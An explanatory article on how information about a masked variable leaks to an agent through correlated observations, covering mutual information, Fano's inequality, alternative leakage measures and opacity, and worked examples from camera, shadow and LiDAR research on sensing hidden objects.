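# How a masked variable leaks through correlated observations, and how to measure the leak

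## Why information survives when a variable is masked

In robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by trial and error on a reward), masking a variable means removing it from what an agent observes while leaving it in the world or the simulator. Designers do this to imitate a robot with fewer sensors, or to keep an agent from acting on information it shouldn't use. Suppose a designer wants a delivery robot to work without access to the state of a certain door. The designer deletes the simulator's open-or-closed flag from the robot's inputs but leaves the camera. When the door is open, light from the next room falls across the corridor floor and the camera records it. A program that reads the camera image could therefore identify the state of the door correctly most of the time.

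The designer has deleted a feature, which is one entry in the list of numbers the robot receives. Information about the door remains if the other numbers tend to differ between an open door and a closed one. The designer can confirm that the feature is gone by reading the mask's code, but can't tell from the code whether the information is gone, because that depends on how the other numbers vary with the door's state in practice.

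The masked variable, M, is the state of the door in this example. The retained observations, O, are everything the agent still receives. A proxy is any retained feature, or combination of features, that is statistically dependent on M, such as the patch of light. Leakage is the information about M that the retained observations and the agent's past actions carry.

Researchers who study memory in agents rely on leakage. They often take a simulated walking body and mask either all of its positions or all of its velocities. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes both masks among its tasks. Memory can improve performance on such a task only if earlier observations retain some of the useful information that the mask removed.

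### How the dependence arises

In 1956, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that when two events are correlated, either one causes the other or a third event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) reviews several proposed counterexamples. The principle is still a useful checklist for finding proxies for a masked variable.

In the simplest case, the masked variable causes the retained feature, as when an object casts a shadow or an open door lets light through. The retained feature can also cause the masked variable. For example, if a robot's history includes a press on a door's button, that history is good evidence that the door is open, because pressing the button opens it.

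Two quantities can be correlated because they share a cause, even if neither affects the other. For example, a drop in air pressure both lowers a barometer's reading and brings a storm. In a warehouse, rain might wet the loading ramp and darken the skylights, so a robot that isn't given the ramp's friction could estimate it from the brightness of its camera image. Designers can easily miss this kind of proxy because the skylights have no obvious connection to the ramp.

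The checklist should also include one disputed case, in which two variables are correlated because they overlap in meaning. If two regions on a dartboard overlap, a dart that lands in one has probably landed in the other. Neither landing causes the other, and accounting for the throw does not remove the correlation. A simulator's variables can overlap in the same way. If a designer deletes the "door open" flag but keeps the hinge angle, the observations still show whether the door is open.

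Some variables affect what an agent observes only when it acts. The same motor command lifts a heavy box more slowly than a light one, and a closed door stops a robot that tries to drive through it. The proxy here is the action outcome, the difference between the expected result of an action and the result the agent measures. An agent that navigates without vision has little other information about its surroundings.

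Finally, successive readings of one sensor can reveal a rate of change that no single reading contains. Two positions and the time between them give an estimate of velocity:

v ≈ (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) / Δt

*ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (2023) gives this as the likely reason its agents did well on simulated robots when they observed only positions. The same paper found velocity-only tasks much harder and calls it impractical to deduce position from velocity alone. Adding up velocities gives the displacement since the start, but the agent still needs to know where it started. If the simulator begins every episode in the same pose, the starting position is known, and only accumulated error limits how well the agent can recover the masked position.

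An agent may need only modest memory for such tasks. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports experiments in which agents controlled simulated bodies with positions or velocities masked. Some agents had a frozen recurrent network, so training never adjusted the part that carries a running internal state from step to step. Across seven observation settings, agents with one frozen design reached an average return (total reward) of 791.8, which is 95% of the 831.9 they reached when the same design was trainable. With a second design, the frozen version reached 772.9, which is 92% of the trainable version's 842.8. These returns measure how well the agents moved. They don't show how much of the masked quantity the agents recovered, or whether they needed it.

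### Observation, history and belief

The standard model for an agent in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world has a state. Each action changes the state with certain probabilities, and the agent then receives an observation that depends on the state without fully revealing it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, write the history up to step t as all the observations and actions so far:

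h = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

*A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) points out that the latest observation generally carries less information than the history, and the velocity example shows why. A mask that appears to work on a single frame can therefore fail over ten frames.

The belief b is the probability distribution over the current state given the history. To update it, the agent first accounts for how its action a may have changed the state s, then weights each possible new state s′ by how likely the new observation o′ would be in that state.

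b′(s′) = p(o′ | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. The belief keeps everything in the history that matters for decisions, so an agent that stores only the belief can do as well as one that stores the whole history.

The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a set of course notes on robot state estimation, works through an example in which a robot estimates whether a door is open. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is. Its camera registers "open" 60% of the time when the door is open and 20% of the time when it is closed, so one "open" reading raises the belief to 0.75. The robot then pushes the door, which opens a closed door with probability 0.8, and the belief rises to 0.95. A second "open" reading raises it to about 0.98. More of the second step's gain comes from the push than from the camera. A designer who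 audits only the sensors would miss the push's contribution, which is why the definition of leakage includes past actions.

An agent can learn this update without having it programmed in. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks on mazes and a simulated hillside, with reward as the only target. Over training, the networks' internal states shared more and more information with the correct belief about the variables that mattered for the reward.

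### Entropy and mutual information

Putting a size on leakage takes three quantities from information theory. Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(M) = −Σₘ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The state of a door that is open half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while the state of a door that is open 90% of the time has only 0.469 bits. An agent that always guesses "open" for the second door will be right 90% of the time without any cue. That accuracy comes from the base rate, so it is not evidence of leakage.

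Mutual information (MI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(M; O) = H(M) − H(M | O)

Here H(M | O) is the average entropy of M that remains once O is known. MI also equals H(M) + H(O) − H(M, O), where H(M, O) is the entropy of the pair, a form that appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. MI is zero only if the two variables are independent, but the ordinary correlation coefficient can be zero even when they are dependent. For example, suppose a sensor reads 0 when a door is closed and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is open. The sensor's correlation with the door's state is zero, yet its reading always shows whether the door is open.

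The leakage from a whole history h is I(M; h), the entropy of M minus the average entropy of the belief about M. In the Chicago example, a single camera reading leaves an average of 0.875 bits of uncertainty out of 1, so the leakage is about 0.125 bits.

Conditional mutual information is what remains between two variables once a third, C, is known:

I(M; O | C) = H(M | C) − H(M | O, C)

Reichenbach illustrated common causes with a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill together because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. With the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's probabilities, each is ill on 17% of nights and both are ill on 7.3%, compared with 2.9% if the illnesses were independent. The MI between the two illnesses is 0.058 bits. Given whether the food was tainted, the conditional MI is zero, so one actor's illness adds no information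 about the other's. For the same reason, if the agent still observes the common cause, deleting a second effect of that cause leaves the leakage unchanged.

### What computation cannot add

A designer might fear that a large enough network could extract more from the light on the floor than the light contains. The data processing inequality rules this out. If the agent's computation produces some result Y from O, and M affects Y only through O, then

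I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; O)

No computation on the retained observations, whether deterministic or random, can add information about M. The MI between the observations and M therefore limits what any current or future agent can infer about M from them. This is the main reason to measure leakage in the observations as well as in a particular trained agent.

Reversible computation does not remove information either. The MIT notes prove that applying an invertible function to one variable leaves the MI unchanged. Rescaling the camera image or shuffling its pixels in a fixed order therefore preserves the MI, though it may slow an agent's learning.

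The condition that M acts only through O needs checking. If the door was open throughout training and is also open in use, the network's weights may encode that it is open, with no observation involved. The cap applies only to computation on existing observations. A robot that drives up to the door and touches it collects new ones, so the relevant MI is between M and the longer observation history.

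The cap also does not predict what a given agent will achieve. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) compared two kinds of learner on the same masked bodies. On a two-legged walker with its velocities masked, the learner that trained on batches of experience reached a return of roughly 1,000, while the one that updated on each step as it arrived stayed near its initial return throughout. A designer who tried only the second learner might have mistaken its failure for proof that the mask worked.

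### The door in numbers

Return to the delivery robot. Let M be open or closed with equal probability, and let the light cue agree with M 90% of the time, whichever state the door is in. Before the robot looks at the floor, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards one state has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy of 0.1:

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

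I(M; O) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

MacKay (2003) uses the same structure in his information theory textbook to model a disk drive that flips one stored bit in ten.

This calculation doesn't use the door flag, so deleting the flag leaves the 0.531 bits unchanged. With both the light and the flag, which was the only direct reading of the door, the robot had the full 1 bit. The mask removed the conditional MI between the flag and the door given the light, which is 0.469 bits, slightly less than half of the information.

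Bits do not rise in step with accuracy, as the same calculation shows for cues of other strengths:

| How often the cue agrees with the door | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.919 |
| 100% | 1 |

A cue that is right 75% of the time is halfway between guessing and certainty in accuracy, but it carries less than a fifth of a bit. Weak cues can still add up. In MacKay's example, a majority vote over three independent copies of each bit cuts the error from 10% to about 3%. The door example is easy because its probabilities are given. In a working simulator, the designer has only samples and must estimate the mutual information from them.

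## Deciding what must stay hidden and how much leakage counts

The mutual information between a door and a robot's observations depends on which fact about the door the designer wants to hide, how much the robot remembers, and what other information it may have. The designer has to settle these points, and choose how much leakage to accept, before collecting any data. Otherwise two people can test the same mask correctly and get different numbers.

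### The variable, the observer and the permitted knowledge

"The state of the door" is too vague to test. It could mean the hinge angle in degrees or only whether the door is open or closed, and a robot that can't estimate the angle may still tell open from closed.

The designer also needs to specify which of the variable's values, past or present, must stay hidden. *Comparing the Notions of Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) distinguishes secrets about the current state, the starting state and states in the recent past. A mask can hide one of these and expose another. Suppose a lamp comes on five steps after a door opens. The robot then knows that the door opened five steps ago, but the door may have closed since, so the robot may know little about whether it is open now. The lamp is acceptable if only the door's current state must stay hidden, but it is a serious leak if the designer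 wants to hide whether anyone used the door.

Next comes memory. A controller that reads only the latest frame has at most I(Mₜ; oₜ) bits about the door at step t. One that stores everything has up to I(Mₜ; hₜ). The designer should assume the longest memory that any agent under the mask will have. If the robot keeps its memory between episodes and the door stays as it was, the history has to include the earlier episodes too. The basic target is therefore

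I(Mₜ; hₜ)

for a stated way of acting, since a robot that never goes near the door collects less evidence about it.

Some knowledge is legitimate. Suppose the robot needs a clock for its work, and the door is open 90% of the time on the day shift and 10% of the time on the night shift. If the shifts are equally long, the clock alone carries 0.531 bits about the door, as much as the patch of light did in the earlier example. The designer has already accepted that leak by leaving the clock in place. With K standing for permitted knowledge, the target becomes

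I(Mₜ; hₜ | K)

If the light's errors don't depend on the shift, the light adds 0.211 bits to what the clock reveals, less than half of what it reveals alone. The designer should fix K before testing. Otherwise, adding leaky features to K after seeing the results can make any mask pass, because a feature has zero conditional mutual information with the masked variable once K includes it.

### Why features cannot be cleared one at a time

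A tempting shortcut is to test each retained feature separately and clear every feature that carries almost no information about M. A staircase lamp shows why this fails. Such a lamp often has one switch at the top of the stairs and another at the bottom, and it is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. Let M be whether the lamp is on, and let each switch, A and B, be up or down with equal probability, independently of the other. Seeing A alone leaves the lamp at 50–50, and so does seeing B alone. Seeing both settles the matter:

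I(M; A) = 0, I(M; B) = 0, I(M; A, B) = 1 bit

This relation is the exclusive-or. Testing each switch separately would reveal no leak, but a robot that sees both can always work out whether the lamp is on. This can also happen over time. If the robot passes A in one frame and B in a later one, the two frames together carry the full bit about the lamp, even though neither carries any information about it alone. Permitted knowledge can have the same effect. Once K includes A, the conditional mutual information between B and the lamp rises from zero to 1 bit, so the designer has to test B again.

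Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use exclusive-or to illustrate synergy, the information that two sources provide only in combination. They separate it from redundancy, which both sources provide, and from information unique to one source. A designer who tests features one at a time will miss synergy, and deleting them one at a time won't remove redundant information because the remaining copy still carries it.

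Ordinary cues also add up, as in MacKay's majority vote. Give the delivery robot three cues to a door that is open half the time, each right 90% of the time, with errors that are independent given the door's state. A majority vote is right if all three cues are right or if exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 97.2%

All three cues agree 73% of the time, which leaves 0.015 bits of uncertainty. Otherwise they split two to one. Two opposing cues then cancel, and the robot is left with 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the same as with a single cue. The average uncertainty is 0.138 bits, so the three cues together carry 0.862 bits. The first contributes 0.531 bits, the second adds 0.211 and the third adds 0.120.

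Scarlett and Cevher (2019) prove in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* that cues which are independent given M together carry at most the sum of their individual mutual informations with M. The staircase switches break that condition, because anyone who knows whether the lamp is on can work out B from A. Even where the condition holds, a small limit per feature can allow a large total leak. A cue that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits and would pass a limit of 0.05 bits, but a majority vote over 25 such independent cues is right about 85% of the time.

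Cues with shared errors add less information. If all three of the robot's cues come from the same patch of light, a parked forklift can spoil all three. Agreement between cues is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Two 90% cues carry 0.742 bits if their errors are independent, 0.531 bits if they always err together, and 0.8 bits if they never err together, because agreement would then be proof. So the designer has to measure the features jointly.

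### Converting between bits and error rates

Fano's inequality relates a limit in bits to how often the robot will guess right. Let M̂ be the robot's guess, Pₑ the probability that it is wrong, and k the number of values M can take. Scarlett and Cevher explain the inequality by resolving the uncertainty about M in two stages.

Given the guess, first ask whether it is right. The answer has at most H₂(Pₑ) bits of uncertainty, where H₂ is the binary entropy. If the guess is right, nothing remains to find out. If it is wrong, M is one of k − 1 other values, which leaves at most log₂(k − 1) bits. Wrong guesses occur with probability Pₑ, so

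H(M | M̂) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(k − 1)

The agent computes its guess from the history, so by the data processing inequality the guess cannot leave less uncertainty about M than the history does. This gives

H(M) − I(M; h) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(k − 1)

For a door, k is 2 and the last term vanishes. If the door is open half the time, then H₂(Pₑ) ≥ 1 − I(M; h).

A designer can use this inequality to convert bits of leakage into a minimum error rate. If the leakage is 0.029 bits, any agent will be wrong at least 40% of the time. The three cues leak 0.862 bits, which gives a minimum error of 1.9%. The best achievable error is 2.8%, so the bound is close but not exact.

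A decoder's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the leakage. If its true accuracy on the same door is 75%, the history must carry at least 0.189 bits. For the 25 weak cues, the vote's 85% accuracy implies at least 0.38 bits, and adding up the leakage from the individual cues gives an upper bound of 0.73 bits. On the earlier door that is open 90% of the time, a decoder must beat 90% accuracy to establish any leakage, and 95% accuracy establishes at least 0.183 bits.

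Accuracy alone does not determine how many bits leak. Suppose a cue reveals the door's state with certainty 20% of the time and is blank otherwise. The robot guesses correctly 60% of the time, the same as with a cue that is always slightly informative. But the first cue leaks 0.2 bits, about seven times as much, because the robot can tell which of its guesses to trust.

If M has many equally likely values, Scarlett and Cevher give a simpler form:

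Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(M; h) + 1) / log₂ k

Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be on any of 64 shelves, which is 6 bits of uncertainty. If 2 bits leak, any agent will name the wrong shelf at least half the time. For a two-valued variable, this form of the bound is negative and therefore useless, so the designer needs the full inequality.

The designer should also decide how close a guess must be to count as a breach. Suppose the shelves stand in eight aisles of eight and naming the right aisle is enough. With the same 2 bits of leakage, the guaranteed minimum error rate then falls from 50% to about 14%, according to Scarlett and Cevher's version of Fano's inequality for approximate recovery.

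### When an average hides the important case

Now let M be whether a person is in a storeroom, which is true in 1% of episodes. A light shows under the storeroom door in half of those episodes and never when the room is empty. The mutual information is 0.035 bits, about the same as for the 60% cue that leaves an agent wrong at least 40% of the time. Yet whenever the light shows, the robot can infer with certainty that someone is there.

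The mutual information is small because the event is rare. Williams and Beer write mutual information as a weighted average of the information about each value of M. In this example, the light carries 2.83 bits about "occupied" and 0.007 bits about "empty", with weights of 1% and 99%. A designer who cares mostly about people in storerooms should use the 2.83-bit figure.

Computer security researchers have a related objection to mutual information. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) points out that an average number of bits suits a channel that people use many times, but an attacker may see only one output. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that each handle a 64-bit secret. One reveals the whole secret about an eighth of the time. The other always reveals nine bits but not the other 55. An attacker with one guess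 succeeds more than one time in eight against the first program and once in 2⁵⁵ against the second, yet mutual information is higher for the second.

Min-entropy leakage corrects that ranking by measuring how much an observation improves a single best guess. As *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) sets out, the calculation starts from the probability of guessing M correctly before and after the observation:

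V(M) = maxₘ p(m)

V(M | O) = Σₒ maxₘ p(m) p(o | m)

Min-entropy leakage = log₂ [V(M | O) / V(M)]

For the storeroom, this measure does even worse than mutual information. The robot would already be right 99% of the time by guessing "empty", and the light raises that to 99.5%, so the leakage is 0.007 bits. The reason, according to *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023), is that the measure concerns the most likely value and largely disregards the others.

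One remedy is to weight the guesses. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) describes a generalisation called g-leakage, which replaces the probability of a correct guess with the guesser's expected gain. If correctly guessing "occupied" is worth 99 times as much as correctly guessing "empty", observing the light multiplies the expected gain by 1.5, and the leakage is log₂ 1.5, or 0.585 bits.

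A designer who can't defend a particular set of weights can use maximal leakage. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it by taking the largest increase in guessing success over every discrete quantity that depends on M, including random ones. For discrete variables it has a short formula:

L(M → O) = log₂ Σₒ maxₘ p(o | m)

The maximum is taken over every value of M that can occur, regardless of its probability. For the storeroom, the largest probability of seeing the light is 0.5 and the largest probability of seeing no light is 1. These sum to 1.5, so the leakage is again 0.585 bits, and it would be the same if the room were occupied half the time. Issa and colleagues prove that maximal leakage is never smaller than mutual information and can exceed any fixed multiple of it. Their version for permitted knowledge uses the value of K that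 gives the most leakage, so a cue that leaks only on the night shift counts in full.

Maximal leakage still discounts a revealing observation that is rare even when the event happens. If the light showed in only 1% of occupied episodes, maximal leakage would fall to 0.014 bits. *Maximal Guesswork Leakage* (2024) studies a related measure in a pointwise form, which assesses a single observation rather than the average. In the storeroom, seeing the light once raises the probability of "occupied" from 1% to 100%. Issa and colleagues show that maximal leakage between two jointly Gaussian variables is infinite unless they are independent, so the designer may first have to group a continuous M into a finite number of values. They also show that estimating maximal leakage from samples is feasible only if the designer knows a lower limit on the probability of M's rarest value.

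### Requiring that the agent is never certain

Control theorists have a criterion, called opacity, that doesn't use probabilities. They apply it to discrete-event systems. In these models, events change the state of the world, and an observer sees only some of what happens. The designer labels certain states as secret, and the system is opaque if the observer can never be certain that it is in one of them.

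To check this, the designer tracks the set of states compatible with everything the observer has seen so far. Current-state opacity requires this set to always contain at least one non-secret state. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Yin, 2026) describes further versions for the starting state, for states up to K steps back, for any past state and for predictions of a future secret state. If the only relevant observation is the lamp that comes on five steps after a door opens, the open door satisfies current-state opacity but fails five-step opacity.

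*Strong current-state and initial-state opacity of discrete-event systems* (2021) argues that the standard definitions miss some privacy requirements. Its stronger version requires every run that ends in a secret state to produce the same observations as some non-secret run. *Existential Opacity for Discrete-Event Systems with State Observations* (2026) relaxes the requirement so that only some secret behaviours need a non-secret match. This suits a planner looking for one concealed route, but it is too weak for a mask that has to work in every episode.

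In the worst case, exact checking requires the designer to examine every possible set of states, and a model with only 20 states has more than a million such sets. Yin notes that the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that works on all models.

Because opacity ignores probabilities, it permits very large leaks. Suppose the robot takes ten independent readings of a cue that is right 90% of the time, and all ten indicate an open door. If the door was equally likely to be open or closed beforehand, the odds that it is open are now about 3.5 billion to one. The system still counts as opaque, since a closed door could have produced the same readings. Yin describes probabilistic versions of opacity that address this. One limits the chance that the observer ever becomes certain of the secret. Another limits the observer's confidence after every possible observation,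 but often no algorithm can decide whether a system meets that limit.

The criteria rank cues differently:

| Cue | Mutual information (bits) | Min-entropy leakage (bits) | Maximal leakage (bits) | Can the cue make the secret certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, door open half the time | 0.029 | 0.263 | 0.263 | No |
| 90% accurate, door open half the time | 0.531 | 0.848 | 0.848 | No |
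| Light under the storeroom door | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.585 | Yes |

A designer can combine an average limit with a limit on individual cases. For the delivery robot with a clock, the designer might choose to hide whether the door is open at the current step, assume the agent remembers the whole episode, and permit whatever the clock reveals. A complete criterion could then allow at most 0.01 bits of additional leakage on average and forbid any history that raises the probability of "open" above 95%. The clock alone lets the robot guess right 90% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the extra 0.01 bits can raise that to 90.3% at most.

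### Hidden is different from irrelevant

An agent's ability to infer M is separate from its need for M, and either can exist without the other. If the mask is meant to protect privacy, a leak matters even if the agent's best action is always the same, because someone else may read the agent's records. If the mask is meant to imitate a robot with fewer sensors, a leak that changes no action may be harmless for the current task.

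Bleile (2025), in *A Framework of Decision-Relevant Observability*, studies when a learner can do without a missing variable. The learner uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the future reward, Q, of each action in each state. Bleile calls missing components relatively ignorable if removing them leaves the expected value of the relevant estimate unchanged. The worked examples use a simpler test, which is that the best action given the observations, o, must be the same for every value m of the missing variable:

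argmaxₐ Q(o, m₁, a) = argmaxₐ Q(o, m₂, a) for all m₁, m₂

Bleile's theorem states that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy if the missing components are relatively ignorable, the learner tries every observed state and action infinitely often, and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

Bleile illustrates this with a two-by-two grid. The agent sees its position but not a "mode" that is either 0 or 1. It earns 10 for reaching the goal, and loses 5 in a trap and 0.1 on each step. In one version, the mode has no effect, and "right" is always the best first action. The average return after 1,000 episodes was 9.79. In the other version, mode 1 reverses every action, so the agent has to choose "left" to move right. The average return was 7.06.

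The result fits the theory, but it comes from a single small simulation with a constant learning rate of 0.1, which does not meet the theorem's condition. Also, the figure of 7.06 is for an agent without memory. The current position does not reveal the mode, but if the mode stays fixed during an episode, an agent that remembers its last action could work out the mode from where its first move took it.

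The same-action test also gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem. If one action is best whatever the value of M, a policy that ignores M can be optimal, but Q-learning may still fail to find it. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right. Left gives a reward of 10 on quiet days and 2 on busy days, while right gives 9 and 1, so left is always better. At the junction, quiet and busy days are equally common, but the robot also starts some episodes inside the left corridor, and only on busy days. If those extra starts are as frequent as its trips there from the junction, its average reward is 4 in the left corridor and 5 in the right, so Q-learning would choose right. Bleile's formal definition compares expected values rather than best actions, and a designer who relies on the theorem has to check that stricter condition.

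*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on visual distractions, uses stricter but clearer conditions. It divides the world into a part the agent can control and exogenous noise, such as a moving background. It assumes that the noise affects neither the reward nor how the controllable part changes, and that the agent can recover the controllable part from its observations. Under these conditions, the agent can drop the noise from its policy's input without losing anything.

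That last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose glare on a camera lens and an open door both brighten the image. A robot that knows the glare level can subtract its effect and read the door more accurately, even though glare affects neither the reward nor the door. Masking the glare would then change what the robot can infer about the door, and possibly what it should do.

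## Checking light, radio and sound

After deciding what must stay hidden, the designer works out how the masked object could affect each retained sensor. An object outside a camera's view can block light from reaching a visible surface or reflect extra light onto it. It can also reflect a laser or radar pulse back by way of a wall, and it may make a noise. Engineers who want robots and cars to detect hidden people have measured these effects.

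These results answer only part of the designer's question. Most of the systems learned from recordings labelled with the right answer, and the others used physical models or hand-written rules designed to find the hidden object. If such a detector works, the sensor's output must contain the information, because computation can't create it. But an agent trained to deliver parcels has no labels for hidden people and may get no reward for finding them, so it might never learn to extract that information.

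### Shadows and indirect light

*ShadowCam* (2018), an early robotic example by Naser, Gilitschenski and colleagues, detects moving obstacles behind corners for autonomous vehicles. A person approaching a corner from the far side blocks some of the light that would reach the ground on the near side, so the vehicle's camera can record a faint moving shadow before the person comes into view.

Light can leak information about hidden people even without a corner or a visible shadow. In *What You Can Learn by Staring at a Blank Wall*, Sharma, Aittala and colleagues (2021) placed a camera outside a room and pointed it at a blank wall inside. People moved around in the part of the room the camera couldn't see, 2 to 5 metres from the wall, and cast no shadow on it visible to the naked eye. The camera could therefore detect them only through indirect light. Lamplight reaches the wall by many routes,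 some via other surfaces, and a moving person blocks some routes and creates others.

The resulting change in the wall's brightness was often less than 1% of the maximum pixel value. Its power was 5 to 35 decibels below the camera's noise, and often at least 20 below. A 20-decibel gap means the noise has 100 times the signal's power, and a 35-decibel gap means it has about 3,200 times.

To recover the signal, the researchers first subtracted the average of all the video's frames from each frame, which removed the steady light. They also filtered out a slow variation caused by the flicker of electric lamps. To detect sideways movement, they averaged each frame over its height, which reduced it to a single row of pixels. They then placed the rows side by side in time order to make a space-time plot, with position along the wall on one axis and time on the other. One moving person leaves a blurry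 track on the plot, and two people leave a more complicated texture.

Each pixel in the plot combines about 30,000 pixels of video. Averaging cancels most of the random noise but keeps the change in light that the pixels share. The noise power falls by a factor of 30,000, or about 45 decibels, so a signal that started 35 decibels below the noise can be about 10 decibels above it after averaging. A low-resolution image therefore offers little protection, since shrinking an image by averaging neighbouring pixels is one of the steps Sharma and colleagues used to bring the signal out.

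They trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on plots from 20 scenes and tested it on five new ones. It distinguished between zero, one and two moving people with 94.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. By Fano's inequality, this implies that the plots contain at least 1.2 of the possible 1.58 bits of information about the number of people. A second network used plots of both horizontal and vertical movement to distinguish walking, jumping, crouching, waving and no activity with 93.7% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Five scenes is a small test set, but they also ran the system live in new places, including ten outdoor settings, without retraining it.

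Clip length makes a large difference. The figures above are for 17-second clips. With clips of about four seconds, accuracy fell to 79.4% for the number of people and 88% for the activity.

Sharma and colleagues also derived a formula for the strength of the signal. If a person with visible area A faces the wall from a distance d, the power of the change in light is approximately

P ≈ [α A √q (Lₚ − Lₛ) / (π d²)]²

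Here α is the wall's reflectivity, q is the fraction of time the person is near the wall, and Lₚ and Lₛ are the brightness of the person and the surroundings. Doubling the distance reduces the power to a sixteenth, or by 12 decibels. Clothes that match the background also weaken the signal, because they make Lₚ − Lₛ small. Measurements at four distances and three light levels roughly followed the predicted pattern.

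Dim light also reduces accuracy, and turning up the camera's gain doesn't help because it amplifies the noise too. Irregular lighting, such as the light from a television, can obscure the signal. Two people who walk in step may look like one.

The method detects movement, so its accuracy depends on how the designer has defined M. Subtracting the mean frame removes the constant effect of a person standing still, and the "no activity" recordings look the same as those of an empty room. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a mask would hide a motionless person. A door that stays open for a whole clip would disappear from the plot in the same way, but an agent that remembers how the wall looked in earlier episodes could still notice the difference.

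The subtraction also requires each pixel to show the same patch of wall in every frame. A moving robot would have to align its frames first, but one waiting beside the wall could use the method unchanged.

### Late returns in a range sensor

LiDAR, a range sensor found in many robots and some phones, sends out laser pulses and times their return. If a pulse comes back after t seconds, the surface is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Low-cost sensors build a histogram of photon arrival times, then usually report only the distance for the main peak.

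Some photons arrive later because they travel from the sensor to a visible wall, then to a hidden object, and back via the wall. The sensor already measures the distance to the wall, so the extra delay gives the distance from the wall to the object. Timing at one spot on the wall places the object somewhere on a hemisphere around that spot, and measurements at other spots narrow down its position.

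Two robots with the same LiDAR sensor can leak very different amounts, because the standard output of one depth per pixel discards the late photons that the full histogram keeps. The designer therefore needs to know exactly which output the agent receives.

In *Imaging Hidden Objects with Consumer LiDAR via Motion Induced Sampling*, Somasundaram, Young and colleagues (2026) used the late photons recorded by a smartphone-grade sensor with about 100 pixels. A single frame was too noisy to locate a hidden object, so they combined many frames with a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about the object's position, 1,000 in this case. For each new frame, the filter moves the guesses slightly to allow for motion and calculates what the sensor would have measured if each guess were right. It then drops guesses that fit the real measurement badly and duplicates those that fit well.

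The researchers tested the filter on a patch 25 centimetres square, which a motorised stage moved to 100 positions. The average error was 4.7 centimetres. They had given the filter the patch's shape. The patch was also retroreflective, meaning it sent light back towards its source, as a road sign does. An ordinary matt surface scatters light in all directions, so the signal falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square. The system could also track matt objects, but less well.

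The error grew as the patch moved away from the part of the wall the sensor was imaging. The team's project page, *Seeing Around Corners with Consumer LiDAR* (2026), calls the system an early research prototype. It lists ranges of several metres and unpredictable motion among the unsolved problems.

Somasundaram and colleagues also used a hidden object to locate the sensor itself. The sensor faced a blank wall, and the object stood still in a known position outside its view. The filter tracked the sensor's movement along the wall using the late photons. A raw LiDAR histogram could therefore reveal a robot's position even when its coordinates are masked and it faces a blank wall.

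The particle filter needs a physical model of how light travels. Behari, Rivero and colleagues (2026), in *DENALI*, tested whether neural networks could manage without one. They made 72,000 recordings with a LiDAR module that costs about $10. The hidden objects came in 30 shapes and two sizes, and a motorised frame moved them among 100 positions. The researchers then trained four kinds of network on recordings of nine pixels each:

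| Network | Typical location error | Shape correct (30 options) | Size correct (2 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10.5 cm | 6.7% | 53.6% |
| Convolutional, over time | 4.6 cm | 38.8% | 94.7% |
| Convolutional, over time and space | 4.8 cm | 35.2% | 93.0% |
| Transformer | 5.8 cm | 11.7% | 87.2% |

All four networks received the same measurements. The fully connected network identified size correctly little more than half the time, while the best convolutional network was right about 95% of the time. If a designer had tried only the fully connected network, the histogram would have seemed to contain almost no information about size.

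The conditions made the task easier for the networks. Behari and colleagues covered the objects with retroreflective tape and kept the sensor and wall in fixed positions. They also split the recordings at random, 70% for training and 30% for testing. Since they had recorded every arrangement three times, about nine in ten test recordings had a near-copy in the training set. The results in the table therefore apply to objects and a setting that were already in the training data.

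The networks generally performed better on large objects and on those near the wall. But if an object was too close to the wall, its late return merged with the wall's return and the networks couldn't locate it. Less precise timing did little to hide an object's location. When the researchers used only the centre pixel and blurred the arrival times by about 600 picoseconds, in which light travels 18 centimetres, the location error rose only from 8.0 to 8.2 centimetres. Accuracy on size fell further, from 86% to 79%.

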